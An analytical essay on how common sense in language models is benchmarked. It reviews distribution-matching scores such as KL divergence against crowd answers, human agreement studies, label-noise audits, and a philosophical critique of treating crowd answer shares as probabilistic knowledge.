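Cheng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProtoQA, wanted a score that depended on how often a machine gives each answer. They also wanted to test the assumptions people leave unstated, so they built their questions from details missing in ordinary sentences. A program analysed the grammar of nearly 64,000 short descriptions of everyday scenes, such as somebody putting cheese on a pizza, and flagged where they didn't say who was acting, why, with what, when or where. The researchers chose 101 of the roughly 228,000 gaps at random, with a balance of types, and collected 100 answers to each from crowd workers. For the pizza scene, a worker might answer that the purpose is to stop being hungry, or that the tool is a spoon.

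Scoring a machine then takes four steps:

1. Sort people's answers into groups by meaning, so that "kettle" and "teapot", for example, may count as one answer.
2. Put the same question to the machine many times and match each of its answers to one of the groups.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group, for people and for the machine.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of shares are.

For the last step they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P(x) is the share of people who give answer x, and Q(x) is the machine's share, then

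D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where Σ means adding up over all the groups and ln is the natural logarithm. If the shares are identical, every logarithm is 0 and so is the divergence. Otherwise it is positive, and it has no upper limit. One way to read it is as extra surprise. Somebody who expected people to answer as the machine does would be more surprised by their answers, on average, than somebody who knew the true shares, and the divergence measures how much more.

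For the two machines in the boiling-water example, the calculation is:

- Machine A: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.08) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.02) ≈ 0.56
- Machine B: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.35) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) ≈ 0.006

The largest part of machine A's penalty, 0.46, comes from "germs", an answer that one person in five gave and the machine almost never did. The measure penalizes nonsense much less. If machine B gave an absurd answer a tenth of the time and kept its other answers in the same proportions, its divergence would rise only to about 0.11. If the scorer dropped absurd answers before working out the shares, they wouldn't raise the divergence at all.

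A machine that never mentions germs would have an infinite divergence, because the formula would divide by zero. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary answer to every group before calculating the shares, but this makes the penalty depend on how many answers are collected. Suppose a machine says tea 60% of the time, cooking 40% and germs never. Measured against 100 people with the shares in the table, it scores about 0.23 if it answers 30 times and about 0.58 if it answers 200 times, because the imaginary answer for germs makes up a smaller share of the larger sample. Cheng and colleagues took 200 answers per question from one version of GPT-2 but had only 30 from the people they used as a baseline. Small samples are also noisier, which would have counted against the people, so it is hard to say which side gained overall.

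Cheng and colleagues chose to collect 100 answers for the reference group on statistical grounds. If the answers fall into no more than eight groups, there is at least a 95% chance that the shares among 100 people diverge by less than 0.2 from the shares in the population they came from. The typical error is around 0.035. But that population consists of English-speaking crowd workers in the United States, so more answers from them would not show how people elsewhere see boiling water. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave a broader collection for later.

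The reference shares also exclude answers that Cheng and colleagues judged to be mistaken. They sorted these into a group labelled "wrong" and discarded it before scoring any machine. This is sensible, since a few crowd workers will misread any question. But it makes the standard depend partly on someone's judgement of which answers are acceptable, and an unusual answer from another way of life could look like a mistake.

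### Can a program do the scoring?

Sorting the answers to a single question by hand can take ten minutes, so Cheng and colleagues wrote a program, ProbEval, to do it. The program turns each answer into a list of numbers that reflects how its words are used, and groups answers whose lists are similar. It then matches the machine's answers to these groups. The most successful version uses WordNet, a database of synonyms, to help with the matching.

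To check the program, the researchers created many sets of answer shares by mixing a model's answers with people's answers and random noise. They scored each set twice, once with the program and once with groups and matches that human experts had made or checked. The two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means they ranked the sets identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Using the experts' groups with the program's matching raised this to 0.79. The correlation for ProtoQA's score was only about 0.25 on the same questions.

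This is good evidence that the program can replace people in sorting answers. It isn't evidence that people think a low divergence means good common sense, because the "human" score was also a KL divergence and the experts only decided which answers belonged together. ProtoQA's score measures something else, so it was always likely to match this benchmark less closely.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how the scores coped with particular mistakes. In their example, half of the people asked who will use a helicopter in a disaster say "pilot", 30% say "disaster management team" and 20% say "people". A machine might leave out the team altogether. It might reverse the order, with "people" at 50% and "pilot" at 20%. Or it might get the order right but the shares wrong, at 70%, 20% and 10%. With experts' groups, the correlations with the human benchmark were as follows:

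| Mistake | Ranked-list score (ProtoQA) | Divergence score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing answers | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Wrong order | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Right order, wrong shares | −0.03 | 0.25 |

ProtoQA's score is poor at detecting wrong order because it allowed ten answers here. Experts sorted people's answers into only eight to ten groups, so a list of ten can hit every group in any order. The last row shows a more serious problem for the new method. Machines A and B differ in just this way, with the same order but different shares, and the reason for using a divergence was to tell them apart. The formula can do this, but wrong shares often change the divergence only a little (by 0.09 in the helicopter example, compared with 0.27 for the reversed order), and errors in matching answers to groups can easily hide such a small change. When the program also did the grouping, the correlation fell as low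 as 0.19. ProbEval is therefore much better at detecting a machine that overlooks an answer than one that is somewhat overconfident.

### How people and models scored

Cheng and colleagues set aside 46 of the questions for a final test. These are the average divergences when the models saw no example first:

| Who answered | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 30 more people | 0.06 |
| GPT-2, after training on ProtoQA | 0.61 |
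| GPT-4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.14 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.49 |

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and today's are far more capable, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The gap between people and machines was large, but the 30 people came from the same sort of pool as the 100 who set the standard, so their score measures how well one group of American crowd workers predicts another. A group in a country without clean tap water might have done much worse without having any less common sense. The people's score was three times as high, at 0.18, on the other 55 questions, which suggests that small differences on a test of this size mean little.

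Surprisingly, GPT-2, a much weaker model, did slightly better than GPT-4 after training on game-show questions. It had probably learned how Americans' quick answers are distributed, since it is very unlikely to have contained more knowledge of everyday life. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* deliberately tries to teach a small Llama model this kind of distribution, using the answer shares for 8,714 *Family Feud* questions. Such training may be useful, but it makes a low divergence weaker evidence of common sense.

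### Asking people how likely something is

Nobody reports a credence in any of these tests. The 0.5 for tea is the share of people who gave that answer, and each of them may have been certain or guessing. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked people for probabilities directly. They started from an existing test in which a machine reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers saw pairs from this test and moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was, given the first. The slider had 10,000 steps and was finer near the ends, because people care more about the difference between 0% and 1% than between 50% and 51%.

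People gave widely different probabilities to statements that the original test had all labelled "neutral". For example, given that a man is singing into a microphone, they thought it 95% likely that he is performing a song, 84% likely that he is on stage, 14% likely that he is in a bar and 0.6% likely that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium.

Chen and colleagues collected judgements on 61,597 pairs and trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict them. Its predictions had a rank correlation of up to 0.67 with people's judgements on the test pairs. On a similar set of pairs, a second round of judgements from the same crowd workers, each judging only pairs that were new to them, reached 0.73. BERT also made some striking mistakes, such as giving a probability of 0.72 that a race car sitting in the pits is going fast, which people thought practically impossible.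 In *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025), Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained newer models on the same data and reached about 0.81. The standard is the average of two or three crowd workers' judgements, and a model trained on tens of thousands of such averages can learn to predict them better than a few other workers can, so the higher score doesn't mean that the models judge likelihood better than people do.

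Averaging also hides whether people were unsure or disagreed with one another. Wang and colleagues run into a similar problem when they test their model on a dataset in which 100 people labeled each pair of sentences. To get a single probability for each pair, they count "supports" as 1, "neither" as 0.2 and "contradicts" as 0, then average. A pair that all 100 people label "neither" gets 0.2, and so does one that 20 label "supports" and 80 label "contradicts". Their model's estimates correlate well with these averages, at 0.90 and 0.80 on two sets of pairs, but the averages can't show whether the model has learned to predict people's doubts or their disagreements.

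### Does the machine know the other answers?

A machine that always answers "tea" may still know that people boil water to kill germs. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), which pooled one-word answers from 105 language models, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of 96 categories. "Carrot" accounted for 92% of the vegetables. "Potato" came up in only 4 of 828 answers, though the models surely know that potatoes exist. A group of people would presumably give more varied answers, and a divergence score would penalise the models heavily for the difference. (ProtoQA left out questions like "name a vegetable", on the grounds that they test categories more than common sense.)

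*UnpredictaBench* (2026) helps explain such results. It tests whether models can produce random samples from a known distribution, and finds that they fail in two ways. Some have a poor estimate of the distribution, while others capture its rough shape but keep giving the same few outputs. A test that relies on repeated answers, like Cheng and colleagues' test, gives both kinds of model a bad score, though only the first kind lacks knowledge.

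The score also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model gives its less likely answers. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes each answer's probability proportional to the square root of its earlier value. If machine A's shares in the table came from a temperature of 1, this would change them to 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10 and lower its divergence from 0.56 to 0.08, without changing what the machine had learned. Cheng and colleagues tried a range of temperatures up to 1 and kept the settings that worked best on their 55 practice questions. This is fair to the models, but it means the score measures a model together with its settings.

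A test can also get a model's probabilities without sampling. *SimBench* (2025), which tests whether models can reproduce how groups of people respond, cites research showing that models do this better when they state the percentages in words. Wang and colleagues trained their model to give a probability for each proposed answer, and on ProtoQA's questions these probabilities were close to the shares of people who gave each answer. For yes-or-no questions, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* uses the probabilities that some models assign to the words "yes" and "no", which also removes the need to group answers.

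The choice of method can greatly affect a model's score. In *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well models ranked people's answers by popularity, using the 55 practice questions because the answers to the other 46 are not public. The rank correlation with people was 0.32 when they asked a small model called Mistral each question 100 times and counted its answers, and 0.48 when they used the probabilities the same model assigned to the words of each answer. Their own method, which measures how little a sentence's meaning changes when the answer is added to it, reached 0.49 with a related model.

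Cui and colleagues score only the order of the answers because they think it matters more than the exact probabilities. This makes the test less sensitive to temperature, which changes a model's shares but usually not their order. It also gives machines A and B the same score again. The order may be enough for a household robot choosing what to fetch when someone boils water, since it will bring the teabags either way. But to decide whether to warn a guest who is about to drink from the tap, a robot needs to estimate how likely the water is to be unsafe.

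## How far do people agree about common sense, and how do machines compare with them?

Tests of common sense in machines usually take people's answers as the standard, either as a gold label or as the full distribution of answers. The quality of that standard depends partly on how much people agree with one another. *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) measures this agreement using 4,407 short statements. Each of 2,046 crowd workers in the United States rated 50 randomly chosen statements, so each statement had about 23 raters. The workers said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would.

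The second question matters because people can agree without knowing it. Everyone in a town might privately think the mayor is a fool while supposing that their neighbours admire him. If common sense is what people expect one another to share, that opinion is not part of the town's common sense, even though everyone holds it.

### Scoring a statement

Let p be the share of people who agree with a statement. Its consensus score is

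c = 2 × |p − 0.5|,

which is 0 if people are evenly split and 1 if they are unanimous. Its awareness score, a, is the share of people who correctly predict what the majority thinks. Whiting and Watts combine the two into a score they call commonsensicality:

m = √(c × a).

The score is the geometric mean of consensus and awareness, so it is low if either is low. For example, 19 of 22 raters agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 thought most people would agree. This gives a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a score of 0.83. A statement that nearly everyone rejects can score just as highly if people know that others reject it too.

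The saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up" scored much lower. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed with it, which gives a consensus of 0.14. Even if every rater had correctly predicted the majority opinion, its score could not have been higher than about 0.38.

Plainly worded factual statements about the physical world scored highest. Factual statements, such as "The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church", scored about nine points higher out of 100, on average, than opinions, such as "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love". According to *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Liu's (2024) slides summarising the paper, statements about technology, natural science and geography scored higher than those about philosophy, social science and religion. *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a web page from Watts's laboratory, CSSLab, shows that people systematically overestimate how many others agree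 with religious statements, but their estimates for technical ones are, on average, almost exactly right.

The amount of agreement a study like this finds depends on the statements it uses. Whiting and Watts took 709 statements from books of aphorisms and 668 from the emails of American political campaigns. The others came from the news, two databases built for AI research, and people who wrote statements on request. Campaigns often assert things because other people deny them, and few people would call an aphorism common sense just because it sounds wise. The results are therefore better evidence about which kinds of statement people agree on than about how much of common sense they share.

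### Scoring a person

A person's score also combines consensus and awareness. Suppose Ana rates 50 statements. She agrees with the majority on 40 of them and correctly predicts the majority's view on 45. Her consensus is 0.8, her awareness is 0.9, and her commonsensicality is √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85.

Liu notes that age, education, income and political leaning made little difference to people's scores. People who were better at reading others' emotions tended to score higher, which makes sense because scores depend partly on predicting what others think. But all the raters lived in one country, so the weak effect of background does not show that people in different countries share the same common sense.

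Whiting and Watts also asked how many people share how many beliefs. Nobody could rate all 4,407 statements, so they trained a statistical model on the ratings they had to predict the rest. In a sample of 50 statements, the largest group that agreed on a quarter of them was about 8% of the population. Almost nobody agreed on half of them. The true figures may be lower, because the model tended to overestimate agreement.

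This is less alarming than it sounds, because small disagreements add up, as small risks of error did for the author who apologised in her preface. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of giving the most common answer to any statement, independently of the others. Only about 7% of people would then give the most common answer to all of 12 particular statements (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). The comparison is rough, since Whiting and Watts searched for the statements on which the most people agreed. Still, the calculation shows that people can agree on most statements taken one at a time even if hardly any two of them share a long list of beliefs.

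### Do gold labels match people's answers?

Tests of machine common sense are meant to use less controversial statements than those in campaign emails. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) examined one such test, ComVE, in which the machine has to pick the more plausible of two similar sentences, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". The researchers split 1,000 pairs into single sentences and had five crowd workers judge whether each was plausible. About 90% of the judgements matched the majority's view of the sentence.

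One might put the other 10% down to people clicking the wrong button. If so, mistakes should be scattered evenly over the sentences. The last column of this table shows how the panels would have split, on average, if every judgement had had the same 10% chance of being a slip:

| Split among five people | Sentences | Expected from random slips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1,249 | 1,181 |
| 4 to 1 | 497 | 657 |
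| 3 to 2 | 254 | 162 |

If slips were the only cause of disagreement, fewer panels would have been unanimous and far fewer would have split three to two. The disagreement was concentrated on certain sentences, so something about those sentences must have caused part of it.

Kejriwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method, based on ideas from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. They distinguished level noise, which arises when some people call sentences plausible more often than others do, from pattern noise, which arises when people differ over particular sentences, even if they call equally many plausible. In ComVE, pattern noise was larger. When the researchers kept only workers who had judged many sentences, level noise fell, but pattern noise hardly changed. They found much the same in a laboratory, where six students and researchers answered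 questions about everyday situations such as a camping trip and a visit to the dentist. So choosing more experienced raters would not remove most of the disagreement.

(Their measure of pattern noise has an odd feature. It is zero if people agree about every sentence, but also if they disagree to the same extent about every sentence. It therefore reflects how unevenly disagreement is spread, not how much of it there is.)

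When people disagree about a sentence, its gold label depends heavily on who is asked. If 60% of the population would call a sentence plausible, the majority of a five-person panel will call it implausible about 32% of the time. Kejriwal and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each row of the table. Where the panel was unanimous, ChatGPT got 95% right, whether judged by the panel's majority or by the labels that came with the test. Where the panel split three to two, the same answers scored 70% by the panel's majority and 76% by the original labels. At the time, some of the leading models on another commonsense test were less than a percentage point apart.

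Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, found much less agreement with the gold labels of ten tests. They drew 30 questions from each test and had 240 people rate each possible answer on a slider from 1 to 100. On average, 63.5% of people agreed with the gold label, and for 26.7% of the questions fewer than half did. In a revised version, with nine tests and 117 people, average agreement was 69.7%.

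Part of the difference from ComVE comes from how agreement is calculated. At least 60% of a panel of five will always agree with the panel's own majority, while agreement with a published label can be as low as 0%. But the subject matter probably explains more of the difference. Several of the tests that Ying and colleagues chose require judging whether a remark is ironic, whether a joke is dark or whether an action is morally permissible. Low agreement about irony is a good reason to distrust a test of irony with one right answer per question, but we can infer little from it about questions on kettles or umbrellas.

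### Why people disagree

Carelessness explains some disagreements. A worker who judges "He drinks apple" plausible has probably misread it as "He drinks apple juice" or not read it at all.

Other disagreements come from ambiguous wording, which can lead two careful people to answer different questions. One test labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as "unsupportive", but most people who saw it without the rest of the conversation found it more supportive than not. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used a small language model to look for badly worded questions and options in multiple-choice tests. The model flagged 18.4% of the items in CommonsenseQA but only 2.8% of those in MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects. People still need to check whether the flagged items are faulty. *The Periodic Table of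 LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 2025 audit of HellaSwag, a test in which machines choose how a short description continues, found ungrammatical options and misleading wrong answers. Models often picked the same option even when the researchers replaced the description with irrelevant text.

People may also disagree about a sentence they understand in the same way, without either side being mistaken, because they have different experience or come from different cultures. One of the ComVE sentences was "a dog plays volleyball". Most people have never seen a dog do this, but Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that athletic dog owners may find it quite plausible.

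Finally, people may share the same uncertainty. One laboratory question describes a couple who want to spend a week camping and hiking in New Hampshire. People must mark as true or false the statement that the couple plan a five-mile hike on their first day. Nothing in the description settles it. If everyone has a credence of about 0.5 and has to choose, some will choose "true" and others "false", though their opinions are the same.

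The shares alone cannot show which of these has happened. Ying and colleagues give the example of "The Dress", a photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. The split might suggest that the colours were hard to make out, but nearly everyone was sure of what they saw. Collecting more answers to the same question would measure the split more precisely without explaining it. Asking the same people again, or letting them talk it over, would tell us more:

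| Reason for the disagreement | If the same people answer again later | If they discuss the question |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Many correct their answers | They quickly agree |
| Ambiguous wording | Some change their reading | They find that they meant different things |
| Different experience or culture | Most give the same answer | They may understand one another and still disagree |
| Shared uncertainty | Many change their answers by chance | They agree that nobody can tell |

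These are only tendencies. Repeating a question does not distinguish careless people from uncertain ones very well, because both may change their answers. Discussion distinguishes them better, but people may give in to whoever sounds most confident.

Another method is to ask people how sure they are, a question Ying and colleagues added in the revised version of their study. On some items about irony or imaginary worlds, people's answers clustered at the two ends of the slider and they were confident in them, so they really disagreed. People were also often confident when they put the slider near the middle. Someone who rates a remark 60 out of 100 for supportiveness may be certain that it is mildly supportive, in which case her rating is not a credence of 0.6 in anything.

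Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had already tried to separate real disagreement from noise in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They collected 50 judgements on each of about 500 pairs of sentences, asking people to rate on a slider how far the first sentence supported the second. If people differed only through random slips, their judgements of a pair should cluster around one value, but for about a fifth of the pairs they formed two clusters. The disagreements persisted when people saw more of the surrounding text, which suggests that missing context alone does not explain them.

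### Machines as survey respondents

Tuan Dung Nguyen, Watts and Whiting asked 35 language models the same two questions about the same 4,407 statements for their study *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. Ten of the models were proprietary, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Mistral Large. Anyone can download the other 25, which came from families such as Llama 2 and 3, Falcon, Flan-T5, Gemma, Mixtral and Qwen2.

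The researchers first treated each model as one more person taking the survey. Its consensus was how often it agreed with the majority of people, and its awareness was how often it predicted that majority correctly. They then compared the model with each person in turn, using only the 50 statements that person had rated. Of the 35 models, 25 outscored fewer than half of the people. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and beat 64.5% of people. Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third. Flan-T5-XXL, a much older and smaller model, did about as well as one of the newest versions of GPT-4 in the study.

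The people had a small advantage because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. Nguyen and colleagues tried a second scoring method that accounted for this, and their main results held.

A more serious limitation is that the score rewards agreement with a majority of any size. Three of the statements show how much information this leaves out:

| Statement | People who agree | Answer that earns credit | Consensus score of the statement |
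|---|---|---|---|
| "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic" | 89% | Agree | 0.78 |
| "Experience is imperative to run a country" | 86% | Agree | 0.73 |
| "Eighty percent of success is showing up" | 57% | Agree | 0.14 |

Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the last statement but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it. It therefore lost a mark for consensus, although nine of the 21 raters also disagreed. With so few raters, a different group might easily have produced the opposite majority. The consensus score uses a majority vote instead of the test designer's gold label, but each statement still has one right answer. A machine could get full marks by always agreeing with the majority, and the test would give it no information about which majorities were narrow.

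The newest model in the study, GPT-5, dates from 2025. Today's models are far more capable, but it is hard to infer how they would score. Within families of models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 8.6 percentage points. But the scores had no clear relation to how much users liked a model's answers in side-by-side comparisons (the correlation was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance). For example, users clearly preferred a version of GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, but it scored only slightly higher for common sense (78.4% against 76.8%). A better model might predict people's opinions more accurately and still decline to share them, as Claude 3 Opus did.

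### Machines as whole populations

In the second method, Nguyen and colleagues treat a model that answers "yes" to a question with a probability of 0.7 as a population in which 70% of people would say yes. They then calculate each statement's consensus, awareness and commonsensicality in this imaginary population, as Whiting and Watts did for the real one. "Experience is imperative to run a country" has a commonsensicality of 0.83 among people. In GPT-3.5's population, 95% agree with the statement but only 40% expect others to, which gives a consensus of 0.9, an awareness of 0.4 and a commonsensicality of √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.60.

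A model does well on this measure if the statements that score highly among people also score highly in its population. Falcon-180B had the highest correlation, 0.43, followed closely by Flan-T5-XXL and Mixtral-8x7B. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the people into two random halves and calculated each statement's score in both. The average correlation between the halves was 0.60.

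The correlation of 0.60 between the two halves shows how noisy the human scores are, but a machine could exceed it. Each half has only about a dozen raters per statement, so chance affects both sets of scores. A standard statistical formula implies that the scores from all 23 or so raters would have a correlation of about 0.75 with those from another group of the same size. A machine that knew the true shares in the population would reach about 0.87, because chance would affect only the human scores. The machines were therefore further from the highest possible correlation than the gap between 0.43 and 0.60 suggests.

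Newer models did not always do better. The correlation was 0.33 for GPT-3.5 but 0.13 for GPT-4o, probably because many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes their imaginary populations almost unanimous about everything. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training, which reward a model for giving the preferred answer, push its probabilities towards these extremes. If so, GPT-4o may know as much as GPT-3.5 about what divides people, despite its lower correlation.

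Some of the simulated populations also differed from people in which kinds of statement they found commonsensical. People agreed more about literal statements than about figures of speech, but in the population simulated by Gemini Pro 1.0, figures of speech scored about 3.7 points higher than literal statements. Flan-T5-XXL's results were almost indistinguishable from people's on all six distinctions the researchers checked, such as fact versus opinion and physical versus social.

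Because the statement score uses the spread, it reflects the size of a majority but not which side the majority is on. If 90% of people agree with a statement and 90% of a model's population reject it, consensus is 0.8 in both groups. A machine that reversed all its answers to both questions would keep the same statement scores, and so the same correlation with people. The individual score would reveal the reversal, since the machine would then disagree with nearly everything that most people believe.

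## Does the claim that credences can be knowledge justify scoring machines on human answers?

Cheng and colleagues give a philosophical reason for comparing the spread of a machine's answers with the spread of people's. In a short paragraph, they object that most tests treat common sense as a set of absolute facts. They cite Moss for the view that credences are a form of knowledge, and Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Alan Yuille for the view that the mind works with probabilities. They conclude that common sense consists of probabilistic assumptions, and they aim to match the distribution of people's answers. They don't set this out as a formal argument, but it seems to run as follows:

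1. Credences can be knowledge.
2. The human mind works with probabilities.
3. So common sense is probabilistic knowledge.
4. When many people answer a question, the share who give each answer shows how probable common sense makes that answer.
5. A machine with common sense would have the same probabilities.
6. So a machine's answers should be spread as people's are.

They never state step 4, but nothing else in the argument connects what people know with a count of their answers.

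### Credences that are not knowledge

According to Cheng and colleagues, Moss holds that credences "should be regarded as legitimate forms of knowledge". Moss claims only that they "can constitute knowledge", which requires them to be justified, correct and not merely lucky. Full beliefs can be knowledge too, but a survey of what people believe about vaccines is not a survey of what they know.

The crowd workers in Cheng and colleagues' study earned 15 cents per answer, and nobody asked them what their answers were based on. Many answers probably did reflect knowledge. Most adults have boiled water hundreds of times and seen others do it, so their credences about why people around them boil it may well meet Moss's conditions for knowledge. The same adults may know very little about why people boil water in places without clean tap water. Step 3 is therefore plausible for some questions and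 some groups, but it doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2.

Perhaps Cheng and colleagues cite Moss only to answer the objection that a test of knowledge must have one right answer per question, because only facts can be known. If Moss is right, a person can know that the water is 0.7 likely to be for tea, and a test of knowledge could reasonably ask for that number. But on Moss's theory, the person knows this only if tea *is* 0.7 likely. A test based on the theory would therefore compare the machine's credence with how likely tea is, and people's answers would matter only as evidence of that. Moss also denies that any further fact makes a credence true, so the testers would have to mark the machine by their own credences, which would be awkward.

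### Accurate crowds with uninformed members

The psychology in step 2 supports the argument less than it appears to. Moss's theory doesn't require explicit probabilities in the brain, as Easwaran stresses, and a mind that did calculate with probabilities could still get them badly wrong.

It is also difficult to infer what individuals think from how a group answers. In 2006, the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 35 minutes, or the lifespan of a man who is now 18. The median answers were close to the best predictions possible from the real statistics. This seemed to show that people have accurate probability distributions in mind for cakes, lifespans and much else.

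*Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, 2008) showed that people who know very little could produce the same results. It simulated people who each remember only two examples of whatever the question is about. Each person ignores any example smaller than the number in the question and answers with the smallest one left. Someone who remembers cakes that took 30 and 50 minutes would predict a total of 50 minutes for a cake that has been in the oven for 35, since a 30-minute cake would already be done. If both examples are too small, the simulated person adds 30% to the number in the question.

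In six of the eight subjects, the medians of these simulated crowds were closer to people's medians than the Bayesian model's predictions were. The rule did badly on lifespans because it predicted that a 96-year-old man would live to about 125, but adding a smaller amount fixed this. The simulated answers varied no more between runs of the experiment than real people's answers were estimated to vary.

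Mozer and colleagues' simulation shows that a crowd's answers can fit a distribution that nobody in the crowd has in mind, though it doesn't prove that people reason this way. If they do, the match between the crowd and the world is real, but it is no evidence that any member has probabilistic knowledge.

### Three groups of 100 people

Step 4 has a more basic problem, even if everyone's credences are excellent. Suppose we ask three groups of 100 people whether the water in Ana's pan is for tea, and they have to answer yes or no.

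The "best guessers" all have a credence of 0.7 that the water is for tea, and each gives the likelier answer, yes. The "matchers" have the same credence, but each says yes with a probability of 0.7, as people sometimes do when they repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on. In the "convinced" group, 70 are sure that the water is for tea and 30 are sure that it isn't.

Now suppose they all notice a packet of pasta beside the stove, which is seven times as likely to be there if the water is not for tea than if it is. For anyone whose credence in tea was 0.7, the odds on tea were 0.7 to 0.3. They become 0.7 to 2.1, so that person's credence should now be 0.25.

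| Group | Credence in tea at first | Say yes at first | Say yes after seeing the pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guessers | 0.7 for everyone | 100 | 0 |
| Matchers | 0.7 for everyone | About 70 | About 25 |
| Convinced | 1 for 70 people, 0 for 30 | 70 | 70 |

The best guessers and the matchers have the same opinion about the water but give different spreads of answers. If their credence meets Moss's conditions, they all know that tea is 0.7 likely. If a machine had exactly this knowledge and picked its answers as the matchers do, its spread would match theirs but its divergence from the best guessers would be 0.36 (the natural logarithm of 1/0.7), so the test would penalise it for a difference in how it picks an answer.

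The matchers and the convinced give nearly the same spread of answers at first, although no two people from different groups have the same credence. Nobody in the convinced group thinks that tea is 0.7 likely, so nobody in that group knows that it is.

The share of people in the convinced group who say yes is 0.7, which is also the average of their credences, but it is a poor definition of what the group *as a whole* thinks because it doesn't respond to evidence as a credence should. The pasta should lower a person's credence from 0.7 to 0.25, yet the group still splits 70 to 30. The split also stays the same if "sure" means a credence of 0.99, because the pasta lowers that only to about 0.93. There may be better definitions, but Moss's theory doesn't supply one, since it concerns the credences of one person at a time. The same is true of the work of Pavese, whom Cheng and colleagues also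 cite.

Asking people for their credences helps show which kind of group one has. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) did this for 210 everyday inferences in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. For example, they asked how likely it is, given that a drought occurred in a region, that the crops perished, or that the water became contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100. Kamath and colleagues analysed the individual ratings, since averages like those in Chen and colleagues' data can hide disagreement.

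For each inference, the ratings seemed to cluster around a single value, so these people were not like the convinced group. (With fewer than 30 ratings, the statistical test could have missed a small second cluster.) But they weren't much like the other two groups either. Whenever the typical rating was near the middle of the scale, individual ratings were widely scattered. In these cases people are unsure and differ about how unsure to be, so a shared credence of exactly 0.7 is a simplification.

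### When many people are wrong

Suppose we ask 100 people what to do first when a pan of oil catches fire, and 55 say to pour water on it while 45 say to cover it with a lid. Water on burning oil can throw flames across the kitchen. A machine that recommends water 55% of the time matches people's answers exactly, so its divergence is 0. A machine that recommends the lid 99% of the time has a divergence of about 1.85, which is worse than any model Cheng and colleagues tested.

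Cheng and colleagues might avoid this result, because they discard answers they judge to be mistaken. If they discarded "pour water on it", the lid would be the only answer left and the careful machine would do well. This gives a better standard for most purposes, but it shows that they don't want a machine to copy whatever people say. The argument from Moss leaves open who should decide which answers to discard.

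A machine that copies people could still get probabilistic knowledge from them when they are right, as far as copying alone is concerned, since people learn much of what they know from one another. But Konek requires the accuracy of a credence to come from cognitive ability. The machine reproduces how people's answers are split whether or not the split is accurate, as it would have in the burning oil example, so it shows no ability to tell good opinions from bad ones.

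The philosopher Eleonora Cresto argues that algorithmic predictions in law give us no knowledge, not even probabilistic knowledge, though people can have justified credences based on them. Her reason is related to algorithmic fairness, which she thinks is essentially undetermined in legal contexts, rather than to the usual problem with statistical evidence or profiling. That reason wouldn't obviously apply to predictions about kettles, where fairness is seldom at stake. Still, her position shows that one can take Moss's idea seriously while denying that a machine's output gives anyone knowledge.

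### If common sense is whatever a community shares

Some researchers would reject the complaint about errors. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* follows a tradition in sociology in which common sense is a system of beliefs that members of a community uphold together. A person has common sense only if her beliefs match theirs. In the study's scoring, what counts as true depends entirely on what people say. On this view, a community can't be wrong about its own common sense, any more than the speakers of a language can all be wrong about what "kettle" means.

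This is right about conventions. If everyone in a town queues on the left, then the left is the correct side to queue on there. Common sense can also include false assumptions, as long as people share them. If nearly everyone in a town believes that water puts out burning oil, this belief is part of the town's common sense, and a machine without this information will misinterpret people there. But water doesn't put out burning oil, whatever the town believes, so the belief is false and dangerous even though it is common sense in that town.

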